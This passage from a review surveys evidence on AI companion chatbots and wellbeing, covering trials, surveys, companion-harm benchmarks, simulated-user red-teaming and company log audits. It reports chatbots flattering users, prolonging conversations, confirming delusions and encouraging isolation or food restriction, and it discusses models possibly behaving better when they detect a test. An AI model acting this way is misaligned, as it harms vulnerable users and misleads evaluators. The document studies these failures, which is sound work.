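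Assigning people more time with a companion also has a drawback, because using it for half an hour at a researcher's request is different from being unable to resist it. A closer test for people who already use a companion heavily would copy the smartphone experiment described earlier and pay a randomly chosen half of them to cut down.

### People who already had a companion

Surveys reach the heavy and attached users whom trials mostly miss, but they are fully subject to the problem of self-chosen use. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people talk to user-created characters. They measured wellbeing with six questions on a seven-point scale, covering life satisfaction, good mood, bad mood, loneliness, support and belonging. They also collected chat histories donated by 237 participants.

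Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the site, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". People who used chatbots more intensely reported higher wellbeing. Those who came mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower on wellbeing than others with the same intensity of use. The measure of intensity combined daily time with attitudes, such as being proud to tell people about the chatbots, so it is weak evidence about the hours alone. In an analysis based on the donated chats, intensity no longer had a significant association with wellbeing, but companionship still did.

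Zhang and colleagues also found that the wellbeing gap between companionship users and others was wider among intense users. Each additional unit of intensity was associated with 0.30 points more wellbeing for other users, but with about zero change for companionship users (0.30 − 0.31). Intense companionship users were thus about as well off as lighter ones, which is less alarming than the wider gap alone suggests. Willingness to share personal matters with the chatbot is a stronger warning sign, since each additional unit was associated with 0.30 points less wellbeing among companionship users. Neither pattern was significant when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of the relationship instead of their stated main reason for using the chatbot.

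People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use the site for companionship, and they would probably have had lower wellbeing even if they hadn't. In a model that included the number of close friends and relatives but left out intensity, the gap in wellbeing between companionship users and others was only 0.22 points. The survey was taken at one moment, so it can't show that anything became worse. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, nevertheless announced the research in August 2026 under the title *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*.

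*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensely at the start tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more a year later. But initial use did not significantly predict wellbeing a year later, after adjustment for initial wellbeing and current use.

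The negative result was indirect. Earlier use predicted later use, which was associated with lower wellbeing, and the combined association was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Heavier users at the second survey also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for between a quarter and a third of the association between their use and lower wellbeing. The rest was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues see the result as evidence that chatbots displace human company. However, the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so the same pattern would appear if people lost touch with friends first and then turned to chatbots. When the researchers simulated use at dates between the two surveys, the association stayed negative but was weaker the closer the date was to the first survey. It would weaken this way if people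 use chatbots more when they are unhappy, but also if only recent use does harm.

The results are also uncertain because 63% of participants did not return. Most of them had left the website the researchers had used to recruit them. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intense use than those who did not, and a statistical correction can only partly adjust for such differences.

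For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year, which gave them a better view of whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. The results depended on the measure. With a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn called the analysis exploratory and urged caution. Folk told 404 Media that it would be premature to speak of a "spiral", because something else in people's lives could be making them both lonelier and more interested in chatbots.

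Another approach compares users with similar people who don't use companions. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) combines users' own reports with quasi-experiments on social media data, which compare groups that weren't randomly assigned. Posts written at the time avoid the memory errors that affect surveys and interviews. But even a well-matched comparison can miss the reason someone started using a companion. If a person downloads one the week after a bereavement, their posts will probably become sadder whatever the app does.

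Interviews can show individual experiences that averages hide. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), every Replika user interviewed described benefits to their mental health, and many said that relief from loneliness or anxiety had been immediate. About a third of all interviewees, who included users of a second chatbot, also reported negative consequences, such as shame about the relationship. Three Replika users described disturbing experiences during role-play, and one woman's experience had lasting effects on her mental health. The same person can report both benefits and negative consequences, so asking users whether a companion has been good or bad for them may produce misleading answers.

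### Which results can be traced to a design feature

A company deciding what to change needs to know which part of its product caused an effect. Few of these studies identify that part, because most compared a chatbot with something other than a chatbot. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, described earlier and included in the table, instead used steering vectors to vary relationship-seeking behaviour.

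| Trial | People and length | What chance decided | What a difference could be attributed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people, three weeks | Replika or word games | The product as a whole |
| UBC Psychology | 296 students, two weeks | Chatbot, human peer or journal | Having a chatbot instead of a person or a journal |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Text or one of two voices; type of conversation | Voice and manner together; topic |
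| Kirk and colleagues | 2,026 people, four weeks | Strength of relationship-seeking; memory; topic | Each of these separately |

De Freitas and colleagues compared a companion with a task-based assistant, which comes close to a test of design because both were chatbots. But the two chatbots differed in many ways, so the extra relief could have come from the companion's warmth, its questions about the user's day or the user's expectations of a "companion".

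In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that participants whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender ended the month lonelier and more dependent. The researchers had randomly assigned voice users a male-sounding or female-sounding voice, so loneliness can't have led participants to choose a particular voice. They had looked at many characteristics, though, so the result may be due to chance. It deserves a proper test, and a company could easily repeat the comparison, since most voice products already offer both kinds of voice.

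The surveys can't show whether a particular feature caused any of the outcomes they measured. Character.AI may have changed its models and moderation between the two surveys, and Zhang and colleagues had no access to the company's records. De Freitas and colleagues studied Replika's update partly because earlier research could not rule out that people with existing mental health problems are more likely to use companion apps.

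### Minors and people in crisis

The evidence is weakest for teenagers, the group that causes most concern. Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite a nationally representative survey in which about three quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half used one at least a few times a month. Yet their participants were all adults, as were those of Guingrich and Graziano, and the average participant in the trial by Fang and colleagues was 40 years old. The students at the University of British Columbia were closest to adolescence, but a first-year student who has just left home has different opportunities to make friends from a 14-year-old who lives with parents. Among the studies linking chatbot use to loneliness or weaker social ties, Zhang and colleagues also cite one of Danish high-school students. The question of whether lonely youngsters are turning to chatbots is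 posed in its title, so here too the loneliness may have come first.

In an interview with Stanford Social Innovation Review, De Freitas said that young people and the elderly are particularly lonely, and that chatbots aimed at them would need careful instructions and perhaps regulation. These groups could therefore benefit most from companion chatbots but also be harmed most, and studies of working-age adults can't show which is more likely.

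Some people in crisis talk to AI companions. In the chats that Character.AI users donated to Zhang and colleagues, 18% of the conversations with the most personal disclosures involved suicidal thoughts, and 61% involved emotional distress. Participants chose which chats to share, so these figures may not be typical of the site. *The Rise of AI Companions* also cites research suggesting that chatbots can help prevent suicide, as well as documented incidents in which chatbots encouraged self-harm. Neither kind of evidence shows how often a conversation helps or harms someone in crisis.

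Guingrich and Graziano checked whether vulnerable people reacted differently by dividing the Replika group in two based on loneliness, self-esteem, social health, neuroticism and current mental health conditions. The 31 more vulnerable people did not report significantly larger effects on their relationships than the other 47. With groups this small, the analysis could have missed a substantial difference, and findings about people who are lonelier than average may not apply to people who are suicidal.

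Researchers would struggle to justify randomly assigning companions to suicidal teenagers, but they could test safeguards in products that such teenagers already use. A company could randomly vary how its chatbot directs distressed users to human help, for example by showing some users a phone number and offering to help others write a message to someone they trust. It could then ask users whether they contacted anyone. Everyone in the trial would be offered some route to help, and the trial would test a design choice that the company can change.

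## Testing products with simulated users over many turns

A trial with people takes weeks, and the company may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive. Tests with simulated users are much faster, and an evaluator can run thousands of long conversations with a new version before release. These conversations can show how a product behaves towards different kinds of people, but not how it affects them.

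### Single replies and design rules

The simplest automated tests score the reply to a single message, so they don't need a simulated user. *DarkBench* (Kran and colleagues, 2025) tests models for dark patterns, which are design tricks that work against the user, and *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026) tests how models behave as companions. DarkBench uses prompts written for the test, while *EUDAIMONIA* starts from messages that people sent to ChatGPT.

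EUDAIMONIA tests models on nine of the rules developed through consultation with psychologists and trust-and-safety staff at AI companies. Under these rules, a model should not, for example, claim to have a body or hobbies, flatter the user, present itself as a substitute for human company or try to prolong the conversation. Of the 969 test messages, 322 are opening messages that drew a rule-breaking reply in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The other 647 are rewritten versions of other real messages. Each message comes with a list of the rules it could lead a model to break, which makes 3,147 checks in all. An automated judge decides whether a model's reply fails each check.

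In May 2026 the researchers published results for 22 models. GPT-5.5 did best, failing 27.2% of the checks, and Claude Opus 4.7 failed 30.7%. By September, xAI's Grok 4.7 had the lowest failure rate at 13.8%, down from Grok 3's 67.3% only 19 months earlier.

Such a test gives developers something specific to fix. When users showed signs of treating the model as a real person, even Grok 4.7 failed to make clear that it was an AI in 53% of checks. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason for longer before replying barely changed its overall rate.

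The failure rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the set includes a check only if at least one older model failed it. Slightly rephrasing 18 of the messages changed the verdict in 22% of comparisons, and in 39% of those about attempts to prolong the conversation. A verdict on one reply is therefore weak evidence, although an average over hundreds of replies is steadier.

The researchers' full list of rules also covers excessive notifications and support for time limits, but no single reply can show whether a product follows those rules.

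### What happens after the first reply

To test later replies, the researchers selected 229 real conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply broke no rules but a later one did. For each user message, they gave 16 models the conversation up to and including that message and had each model reply. A model failed a check if any of its replies failed it. The table shows six of the models.

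| Model | Checks failed, opening reply | Checks failed, longer conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.2% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30.7% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |

Most rates rise partly because a model that replies several times has more chances to fail. This doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.7 got so much worse while GPT-4o did not. Claude Opus 4.7 used casual, human-sounding speech and flattery far more often in the longer conversations. A developer who looked only at opening replies would have missed this. The researchers have kept these conversations private, so the two best models can't have done well on them by training on the test.

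This comparison is fair because every model responds to the same text. But the earlier replies in that text are ChatGPT's, so the test can't measure how a model's own replies change what the user says next. *SimulatorArena* (2025) makes a related criticism, that tests with pre-written user messages lead to unnatural, shallow conversations.

A simulated user can respond to what the model has just said. In a smaller experiment, EUDAIMONIA used one to continue 270 conversations for three more exchanges. The model broke a rule again in 82% of cases where its opening reply had broken it, and broke it later in 46% of cases where the opening reply had not, so a clean first reply is weak evidence that the model will keep following the rule.

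*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) argues on clinical grounds for scoring the whole course of a conversation. People who developed delusions or became suicidal during heavy chatbot use often got worse over days or weeks, with no clear tipping point. A score for the final message doesn't show when the chatbot began to validate a belief, whether it ever challenged the belief, or whether the user became more certain. Morrin recommends reporting how many turns pass before the first warning sign and how long any safety intervention lasts. Researchers should also check whether results from short tests hold in much longer conversations, since harmful exchanges can run to hundreds of messages.

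In October 2025, OpenAI published a 40-turn test of conversations about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave a smaller share of desirable responses as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version stayed more stable. A test of only the opening replies could have missed most of that difference.

### A paired test of one feature

Longer tests still don't show which part of a product is responsible. For that, an evaluator can apply feature ablation to simulated users:

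1. Write user profiles, each with a hidden state that the assistant can't see. One profile might describe a woman who has just moved to a new city. Her hidden state might be that the friend who cancelled on her was ill, which she mentions only if the assistant asks.
2. Run each profile many times with the feature on and many times with it off. Keep the model, its other instructions and the simulator the same.
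3. Have an automated judge score every reply and then the whole transcript, without telling it which version produced them. The transcript score covers what no single reply can show, such as whether the assistant ever asked for the friend's side.
4. For each profile and turn, subtract the average score with the feature off from the average score with it on. Average these differences across profiles, and calculate how they change as the conversation continues.
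5. To estimate the uncertainty, draw the same number of profiles at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. Do this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of results.

The simplest measure of how the difference changes is:

*build-up = difference at the last turn − difference at the first turn*

In a hypothetical test of an assistant's memory, simulated users with four profiles complain about their friends in one session and return for a second. Each profile has 100 conversations with memory on and 100 with it off. The table shows how often the assistant's reply in the second session treats the complaint as fact. The rate is above zero without memory because the users sometimes repeat the complaint in that session.

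| Profile | Turn 1, memory on | Turn 1, memory off | Turn 10, memory on | Turn 10, memory off | Build-up (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to the city | 20% | 20% | 70% | 30% | +40 |
| Recently separated | 30% | 20% | 60% | 30% | +20 |
| Many close friends | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Student before exams | 20% | 10% | 30% | 30% | −10 |
| Average | 20% | 15% | 45% | 27.5% | +12.5 |

Memory raises the rate by 5 points at the first turn and by 17.5 at the tenth, so its effect grows by 12.5 points. An evaluator who tested only the version with memory would have seen the rate rise 25 points over the ten turns and might have attributed the whole rise to memory, although half of it also occurs without memory.

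Resampling the four profiles gives a range of −5 to 30 points for the build-up, so the evaluator can't conclude that the effect grows. Treating every scored reply as independent would have given a range of roughly 4 to 21 points, which would be misleading because the 800 conversations involve only four kinds of people. The evaluator needs to add profiles rather than run more conversations with the same four.

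A single-reply test could detect the 5-point difference at the first turn but would miss the later build-up, which resembles interaction harm. The memory benchmarks described earlier also compare versions of a product, but they mostly score answers to separate questions after the assistant has formed its notes, rather than measuring how the effect changes over a conversation.

### Conversations designed to provoke failures

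In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the conversation instead of a feature. They created 100 user profiles for each of 13 kinds of harm and gave each profile a matching companion character and a scenario, making 1,300 settings. Ten models played the companion in separate conversations of one, three, five and seven turns. The researchers instructed the simulated user to keep pressing the companion towards a particular harmful behaviour, such as telling the user to cut contact with friends. The model playing the companion saw only the character description and the conversation.

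The share of conversations in which the model showed the harmful behaviour rose from 9.8% at one turn to 19.7% at three, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven. The share rose only from 1.2% to 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna, but from 23.0% to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B.

Longer conversations gave the models more chances to fail, but the risk per turn peaked early. Of the seven-turn conversations that failed, 16% first did so at the opening reply, 40% at the second or third, 28% at the fourth or fifth and 16% at the sixth or seventh. Among conversations that had been safe until then, the chance of a first failure was therefore about 5% at the opening reply, 6% at each of the next two, 5% at each of the two after that and 3% at each of the last two. The risk in a given setting could still have risen, because the models that resisted best made up a growing share of the conversations that were still safe.

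Some models that did well on general safety did worse on harms specific to relationships. The five safest models failed in 9.5% of conversations about disregard, control, manipulation and infidelity, compared with 6.4% for other harms. GPT-5.6 Luna failed 27% of the infidelity tests, in which the companion might declare love for someone else. Whether such a declaration would hurt a user depends on what they wanted from the role-play, so a product team might reasonably give infidelity less weight than manipulation.

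### Supportive replies in two companion apps

Most companion apps offer no programming interface for researchers, so Juneja and Lomidze (2026) used software that operates an app through a web browser in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They wrote nine profiles of people with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, an eating disorder or an incel identity (belonging to an online community of men who resent women over their own lack of relationships). A clinical psychologist chose the most suitable descriptions.

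Gemini 2.5 Flash then played these people on paid Replika accounts. Because apps often treat new accounts differently, each account began with 40 exchanges of getting-to-know-you conversation. The simulated user then raised a series of risky subjects, spending up to 15 turns on each, while another model checked that every message stayed in character.

Juneja and Lomidze classified 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. The rate was 62.5% in the eating-disorder scenarios about making up for food already eaten. When one simulated user described feeling guilty about eating and planning to skip food for a day, Replika promised support "in sticking to your plan tomorrow, no matter what". The app produced no harmful replies when users disclosed active suicidal thoughts, perhaps because that danger is easier to recognise.

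About 91% of Replika's replies supported the user or mirrored what they had said, and roughly 15% of these were harmful. The other 152 replies gave neutral information, changed direction or set a boundary, and two of them were harmful. When the simulated user said they planned to do something dangerous, 72% of supportive replies were harmful. A repeat of the test on Character.ai found a higher overall rate of harmful replies, 35.7%, and again the harm came mostly from supportive replies.

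The labels for the apps' replies did not include hostility, so they can't show by themselves that support caused more trouble than hostility did. A separate emotion classifier provides some of the missing evidence. It detected anger, annoyance and disgust each in fewer than 1% of Replika's replies, so hostility can't account for much of the harm.

Several of the harmful replies would look kind out of context. "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you" might comfort someone after a bad date, but Replika wrote it to a simulated user with depression who was withdrawing from other people. A filter for abusive language would let it through. The researchers did not switch any feature off, so the test can't show whether the model's training, Replika's instructions or the romantic mode the researchers had chosen for the accounts caused the harmful replies.

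### Whether simulated users behave like people

All these results depend on the simulated user writing roughly what a person would write. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) gives one reason to doubt this. Developers train assistants to be cooperative and well organised, and an assistant asked to play a user keeps these habits. As an alternative, the paper introduces UserLM-8b, a small model trained to write the user's side of a conversation.

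*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators with 1,000 real conversations on the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while UserLM-8b wrote 90 and general-purpose models playing users wrote between 309 and 2,102. Simulated users also tended to praise the assistant more, express more joy and reveal more about their relationships and plans. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated users may be too optimistic. But such tests could also exaggerate the effect of memory on interaction harm, because a simulated user who volunteers details about family and friends gives a memory system more to store.

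Simulated users can still be accurate about groups. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people from 52 countries each talked to four versions of a model and ranked them. GPT-4o then did the same while playing each person, based on what they had written about themselves. The simulated users put the four versions in the same overall order, but they picked the same favourite as the person they were playing only 32% of the time, against 25% by chance. By comparison, the version a person ranked first was also the one they rated highest in the same conversations 69% of the time.

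Relationship-seeking replies made people more likely to prefer a version, but had no such effect on the simulated users. An evaluator who relied on simulated users could therefore underestimate how much a warmer companion would appeal to people.

A paired test can tolerate some of these errors. If a simulator complains too often by the same amount in both versions, the excess cancels when the evaluator subtracts one complaint rate from the other. The error doesn't cancel if the simulator and a person would react differently to what the feature changes.

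*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) found an error of this kind. The study used WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Its reaction depended mostly on whether the assistant's position was correct. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulated user corrected it despite being supposed to believe it.

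This would especially distort a test of sycophancy. Suppose a company makes its assistant more agreeable, and the simulated user starts correcting the assistant whenever it agrees with a false belief. The conversation would then return to the facts, whereas a real user might have become more certain of the belief. Claude Opus 5.5 did not have this problem as a simulator, since it changed its pushback with the assistant's stance about as much as real users did, but it pushed back far more often overall. Showing GPT-6 Luna examples of how real users had responded to challenges or endorsements did not make it more sensitive to the difference between the two.

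The choice of simulator can also change a safety score severalfold. Liao and colleagues tried four models as the simulated user in the same 130 settings. The overall failure rate was 5.1% with GPT-4o mini as the user and 18.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. They chose Gemini for the main experiment because it provoked the most failures, which makes sense for finding weaknesses but not for estimating how often failures occur. The simulator also affected how the tested models ranked. GPT-5.6 Luna looked safer than Gemini 3.8 Flash when Gemini played the user, but slightly less safe when Luna played the user.

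Using several simulators is therefore a sensible precaution. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), researchers trained assistants on conversations with different simulators and then tested them with people. Testing each assistant with simulators not used in its training reproduced the gap the researchers had seen with people. This supports using several simulators to compare assistants' helpfulness, but the experiment did not measure dependence or other harms.

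### One profile can become two different people

*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simulated user's past can change with the version of the product being tested, unlike a real participant's past in a randomised trial. A profile leaves out most of a person's life, and the language model fills in the rest from everything in the conversation, including the assistant's replies. Given the same profile, the model may play a serious athlete when a health coach talks in technical terms and someone who rarely exercises when the coach speaks more generally. A difference in satisfaction with the two coaches could then come from the difference between the users rather than the quality of the coaching.

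In the hypothetical memory test, an assistant that keeps mentioning disloyal friends might lead the simulator to invent a lonely childhood for the simulated woman. She would then accept the assistant's view more readily, and memory would appear to have a larger effect than it does.

Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated users about things that the product could not have changed, such as their race or citizenship, and comparing the answers between versions:

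*drift = ½ × the sum, over all possible answers, of the difference in how often users give that answer*

Each difference counts as positive, whichever version has the higher figure. If 60% of simulated users report a lonely childhood with memory on and 40% with it off, and the rest report a happy one, the drift is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. A drift of zero means identical answers, though chance alone will usually push it slightly above zero.

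In experiments on opinion surveys and on assistants that recommended books or films, most simulators drifted. Adding general facts such as income and education to the profiles sometimes made the drift worse. Adding answers to questions closely related to the product and the outcome usually reduced the drift, and the estimated effects changed before stabilizing. An evaluator testing memory should therefore specify how many friends the woman had before she moved and how often she saw them, and use the same answers in both versions.

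### How far automated judges agree

The usual measure of agreement between a judge and a person is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when most replies are harmless. The automated judge in the Replika test agreed with the researchers on 86.8% of 250 exchanges. If the researchers had marked 15% of these as harmful, a judge that called everything harmless would have agreed with them on 85%. If the automated judge had also marked 15% as harmful, its κ would have been only about 0.48.

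Liao and colleagues had people label 390 conversations and found that Claude Sonnet 5's labels matched theirs almost perfectly (κ = 0.95). GPT-4o also did well overall (κ = 0.78), but its κ fell to 0.11 on conversations with Gemini 3.8 Flash, where failures were rare. An evaluator should therefore check a judge separately on the safest models, where a few of the judge's mistakes can outnumber the real failures.

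When Claude Opus 4.6 judged replies in EUDAIMONIA, it agreed with human annotators (κ = 0.71) nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.76). It was less reliable on flattery, where people agreed on 90% of replies but the judge matched them on only 70%. The AI judges disagreed with each other about attempts to prolong the conversation. GPT-5.4 found them in 79% of the relevant replies and Claude Opus 4.6 in 49%, although pairs of human annotators agreed 95% of the time. The three judges tested still ranked the models in almost the same order. A company can therefore use one judge to see whether a new version is better than the last, but it shouldn't compare rates from different judges.

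These comparisons don't show whether judges agree with clinicians. Members of the research group labelled the replies in EUDAIMONIA, and the psychologist in the Replika test assessed the profiles but not the app's replies. A clinician might object to reassurance that a layperson finds kind, or accept a blunt reply that seems cold. Researchers could test this by having several clinicians independently label the same transcripts and comparing the judge's labels with each clinician's.

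Even clinicians could not answer every question from a transcript. Morrin points out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least.

### Tests that look like tests, and models without their apps

A model might behave better if it recognises that it is being tested. Hiding the test's purpose, as Liao and colleagues did, may not prevent this, because a wordy simulated user who keeps steering towards one subject could reveal that it is a test.

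EUDAIMONIA provides some indirect evidence on whether models treat simulated users differently, because it tested them on both real and rewritten messages. Seven people who saw pairs of one real and one rewritten message picked the real one only 29% of the time, so the rewrites did not look artificial to them. Claude Opus 4.6 failed fewer checks on rewritten messages (28%) than on real ones (37%), while GPT-4o failed more (42% compared with 35%). Claude's result could be explained by it recognizing the rewrites as artificial, but also by a difference in topics, since nearly half of the real messages were small talk and nearly half of the rewritten ones concerned personal development. A better test would use real and simulated conversations on the same topics, and check whether the model behaves differently and whether its written reasoning mentions a test.

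A model may also behave differently inside an app. EUDAIMONIA tests models without the instructions, memory and filters that an app adds, and CompanionSafe adds only a character description. The Replika test, like the audit of farewells described earlier, covers the product people use, but the company can change the model or its instructions during the test.

An evaluator could measure the difference by running the same profiles through a model's programming interface and through the app built on it, using the same simulator and judge. If the failure rates matched, the cheaper test of the model would be enough for routine checks. If they differed, the evaluator could switch off whatever features the app's settings allow, such as memory, and see how much the gap shrinks. Outside evaluators can't switch off the app's hidden instructions, so only the company could test their effect this way.

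## Auditing products in real use

Tests with simulated users can show how a product tends to behave. Evaluators need records of real use to find out how often real customers encounter that behavior, and which customers do. Companies hold nearly all of these records.

| Method | Who can use it | What goes in | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Anyone | Accounts that researchers open and run from a script | What the live product sends, including notifications |
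| Donated chat histories | Anyone who can recruit users | Exported conversations, often with a questionnaire | How real conversations develop over months |
| Surveys linked to logs | Companies, or outsiders with donated data | Answers and records of use from the same people | Whether people who use the product differently also feel different |
| Conversation analysis | Companies | Up to millions of chats, and a model that labels them | How common a pattern is, and in which topics |
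| A/B tests with wellbeing outcomes | Companies | Randomly assigned versions and a questionnaire | The effect of a change over days or weeks |
| Holdback groups | Companies | A random share of users who don't get a feature after launch | The feature's effect over months |

### Working from outside

The Replika test in the previous section used test accounts. Researchers could extend the method by opening 40 accounts on an app, following the same script on each for a month, and switching memory off on a random half. They would see whether memory led to more notifications or more personal questions, which a test of the model alone would miss. Companies constantly run A/B tests, so two identical accounts may receive different versions without the researchers knowing. With only one account per setting, a difference between versions could look like an effect of memory, but random assignment of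 20 accounts to each setting should spread the versions fairly evenly. Like other tests with simulated users, the method can't detect harm to a person.

For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users requested their chat histories from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated them to the study. The files recorded when each message was sent and which model replied, so a researcher could check whether someone's evening sessions grew longer after a new model was introduced, but not whether they would have grown longer anyway.

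Many people also decline to donate their chats. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) uses chats from a survey of 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI. Of these, 167 agreed to share their conversations, but 37 supplied only screenshots of fragments, which left 130 people, or 43% of those surveyed. People are presumably less likely to share conversations they are ashamed of, which may be the ones an auditor most needs to read.

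### OpenAI's study of emotional use

Alongside the four-week trial described earlier, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than three million real conversations. It focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random sample of the mode's users with "power users", who on at least one day had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages.

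A language model read the conversations and first checked each one for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, dependence or concerns about self-worth. If it found any, it looked for more specific signs, such as the user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. The company stored only the labels, which it linked to each user's account.

Most of the roughly 6,000 power users, who spoke mostly English, rarely or never showed most of these signs. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. The researchers ranked users separately for each sign, so the top tenth for pet names may not be the same people as the top tenth for seeking support.

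The researchers also received 4,076 replies to a short survey. Only a minority of either group regarded ChatGPT as a friend, but those who did showed more emotional signs in their conversations. This is some evidence that the labels reflect what users feel. The survey appeared only on the website, so it missed people who never used the website. These may include some voice users, because voice mode was at first available only on phones.

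For each power user with at least 14 days of use, Phang and colleagues fitted a line to the daily share of conversations that showed a given sign. The lines were flat or falling for most users and rose for a small group. Some decline was likely regardless of what the product did, because people entered the power-user group on a day of unusually heavy use. The researchers couldn't tell whether the increases came from the model or from events in users' lives.

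Phang and colleagues' comparison of voice and text shows that logs alone can mislead an auditor about a feature's effects. In a set of about 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotional use were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. But their separate trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, found no clear evidence of such a gap. They infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. An auditor with only the logs might have blamed the voice feature for a difference that came largely from who was using it.

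### Counting rare cases

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, across ChatGPT, about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI's definition of concerning use includes exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, obligations or wellbeing. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users was 1.2 million people.

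Rates this low are sensitive to small errors in the classifier. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are over-attached. A classifier finds 800 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which adds 999 people. The company would report a rate of 0.18% when the true rate is 0.10%, and more than half of the flagged users would not be over-attached. If engineers then halved the rate of false alarms, the reported figure would fall to 0.13% even though no user had changed. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its future figures may not be comparable with these.

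OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had produced about 80% fewer replies in real use that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, the model's automated score rose from 50% to 97%. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable replies, but they compared the updated model with GPT-4o rather than the earlier GPT-5. Across the mental health topics they judged, clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

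OpenAI has since made emotional reliance a standard test for new models. In July 2026, it reported that its GPT-Live-1 voice model scored 0.91 on this test, compared with 0.72 for the older voice mode. The scores come from synthetic prompts chosen to be hard, so they can show that the new model's replies are better, but not whether fewer people have become dependent.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

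Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for a wider set of harms in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Researchers can rarely tell what someone values from a transcript, so they mainly measured whether a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes, which they call disempowerment potential. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

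| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user relies on the assistant for moral judgements in general | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

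The last column counts conversations in which, for example, a user acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. Some wrote afterwards, "It wasn't me." Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, since people may regret something without returning to the chat to say so.

The rates also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all use, so a company could halve its overall rate by attracting more programmers, without lowering the rate in conversations about relationships.

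In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average in conversations with signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their own values. Training on ratings could therefore encourage falsehoods that users never notice, though it could also discourage advice they quickly regret. In one test, however, a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering replies.

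The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. New models may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The validation was fairly lenient. The model's rating was within one level of a person's in more than 95% of cases, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would also be within one level for all but the severe ones.

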